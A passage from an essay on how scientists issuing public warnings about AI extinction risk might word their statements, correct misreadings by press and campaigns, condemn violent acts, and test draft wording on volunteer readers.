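| Scientists answer only for accuracy | Keeps the opening two sentences and adds: "These are personal judgements, not measurements." |
| Scientists answer for foreseeable readings | Keeps all 93 words, tests them on readers and adds: "We do not say that extinction is certain." |
| Scientists should campaign | "Ask your representative this week to vote for outside testing. We will be outside Parliament on Saturday." |
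| Alarming warnings belong among specialists, or in calmer words | Sends the probability to regulators and tells the public: "Governments should test the most advanced AI systems before companies release them." |

The campaigners would probably drop the admission of disagreement and lose the signers who disagree. The calmer public sentence is true, but readers wouldn't know from it that half the group feared a one-in-ten chance of extinction, so they couldn't judge whether the tests were worth their cost.

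### Which misreadings to correct

People who issue a warning should correct an interpretation of it if it changes what they claimed or asked for, carries their names, and will reach enough people to matter. By that standard, "until they are proven safe" deserved a prompt correction, because it turned a short-term measure for some models into an open-ended one for AI models in general. "Regulator" deserved an email to the editor. The Center for AI Safety could easily have changed its headline about nuclear war before publishing it. The state lawmakers did not need correcting, because they were making their own argument and did not attribute it to the employees.

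Mistaken readings need quick correction because they can become slogans or, as with 4 Billion Dead, the name of a campaign. But a large group cannot approve a correction quickly. If each of 400 signers independently has a one per cent chance of objecting to a given text, the chance that nobody objects is about 2 per cent (0.99⁴⁰⁰). Signers should therefore agree in advance that one or two named people may correct misstatements of the text, and only those, while everyone else speaks only for themselves. Campaigners may listen more to a researcher who belongs to the campaign than to an outsider, as Extinction Rebellion's change of wording suggests.

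The correction should include a sentence that the newspaper or campaign can print in place of the wrong one. If the wrong sentence included "until they are proven safe", the replacement could be "Scientists want developers to disconnect AI models from the internet for now if those models can hack."

Scientists who issue warnings should also correct themselves publicly when their views change. Kokotajlo did this by listing his old probabilities beside his new ones, whereas Paul Berg did not publish his reassuring letter of 1978. The 300 researchers could promise to answer the same question every year and publish the result, even if their estimate of the chance had fallen and the campaign would prefer that they kept quiet.

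### Disavowing an act or a group

Scientists who have warned about AI risk should condemn a violent act at once, whoever did it, but they should be slower to condemn a group. They have reason to disavow a campaign entirely if its leaders encourage attacks, or if it keeps claiming their support after they have asked it to stop. If it only asks for a halt to AI development, blocks a road or uses a loaded slogan, they can reject the particular claim or tactic instead. Disavowing a whole group for one member's crime punishes everyone who followed its rules, and may persuade the public that the group was violent all along.

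Suppose that somebody sets fire to an empty AI office, and the attacker's motive is still unknown. The 300 researchers might write:

> We condemn last night's attack. Nobody should try to reduce the danger from AI by attacking people or property. Our estimate of that danger has not changed. Parliament is taking evidence on AI testing until Friday.

A good statement condemning an attack leaves out guesses about the attacker's motive and the names of groups that may have nothing to do with it. It does not follow the condemnation with "but", because readers would hear the rest as an excuse. It briefly includes the scientists' estimate of the risk, so that nobody can say the attack made them retract it. A hostile reader could still quote that sentence alone and accuse them of exploiting a crime.

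If the fire had injured a guard, the scientists would do better to publish only the condemnation and their sympathy on the first day, and repeat the warning later that week. Some people would take their silence about the danger as a retreat, but that seems a smaller harm than lecturing the guard's family about AI.

### What the advice rests on

| Advice | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Explain that the proposed remedy would work | Many experiments, mostly on health messages |
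| Recommend a specific measure if the group has one | One experiment, with an invented climate scientist |
| Let the public see that the warners are separate from violent groups | Several experiments and a survey, with small and mixed effects |
| Correct a false claim early | Four climate disputes |
| Name the owner of a probability, and prefer conditions to deadlines | Judgement, based on misreadings like those of Bengio and the climate panel |
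| Report disagreement about remedies | Judgement |
| Include a sentence against violence, and avoid "but" in a disavowal | Judgement |
| Disclose employers and interests | Judgement, and a view of what readers deserve to know |

Drafters could test some of these judgements cheaply by showing the 41-word and 64-word drafts to separate groups of volunteers and asking whether the scientists want a halt to AI development. If 45 per cent of the shorter draft's readers and 30 per cent of the longer draft's readers wrongly said yes, about 160 people in each group would give the drafters an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They should also ask how likely the volunteers now think extinction is. A caveat that stops people wrongly inferring a call for a halt may also lead them to think that the scientists are not really worried, and the drafters need to know that before 300 people sign.
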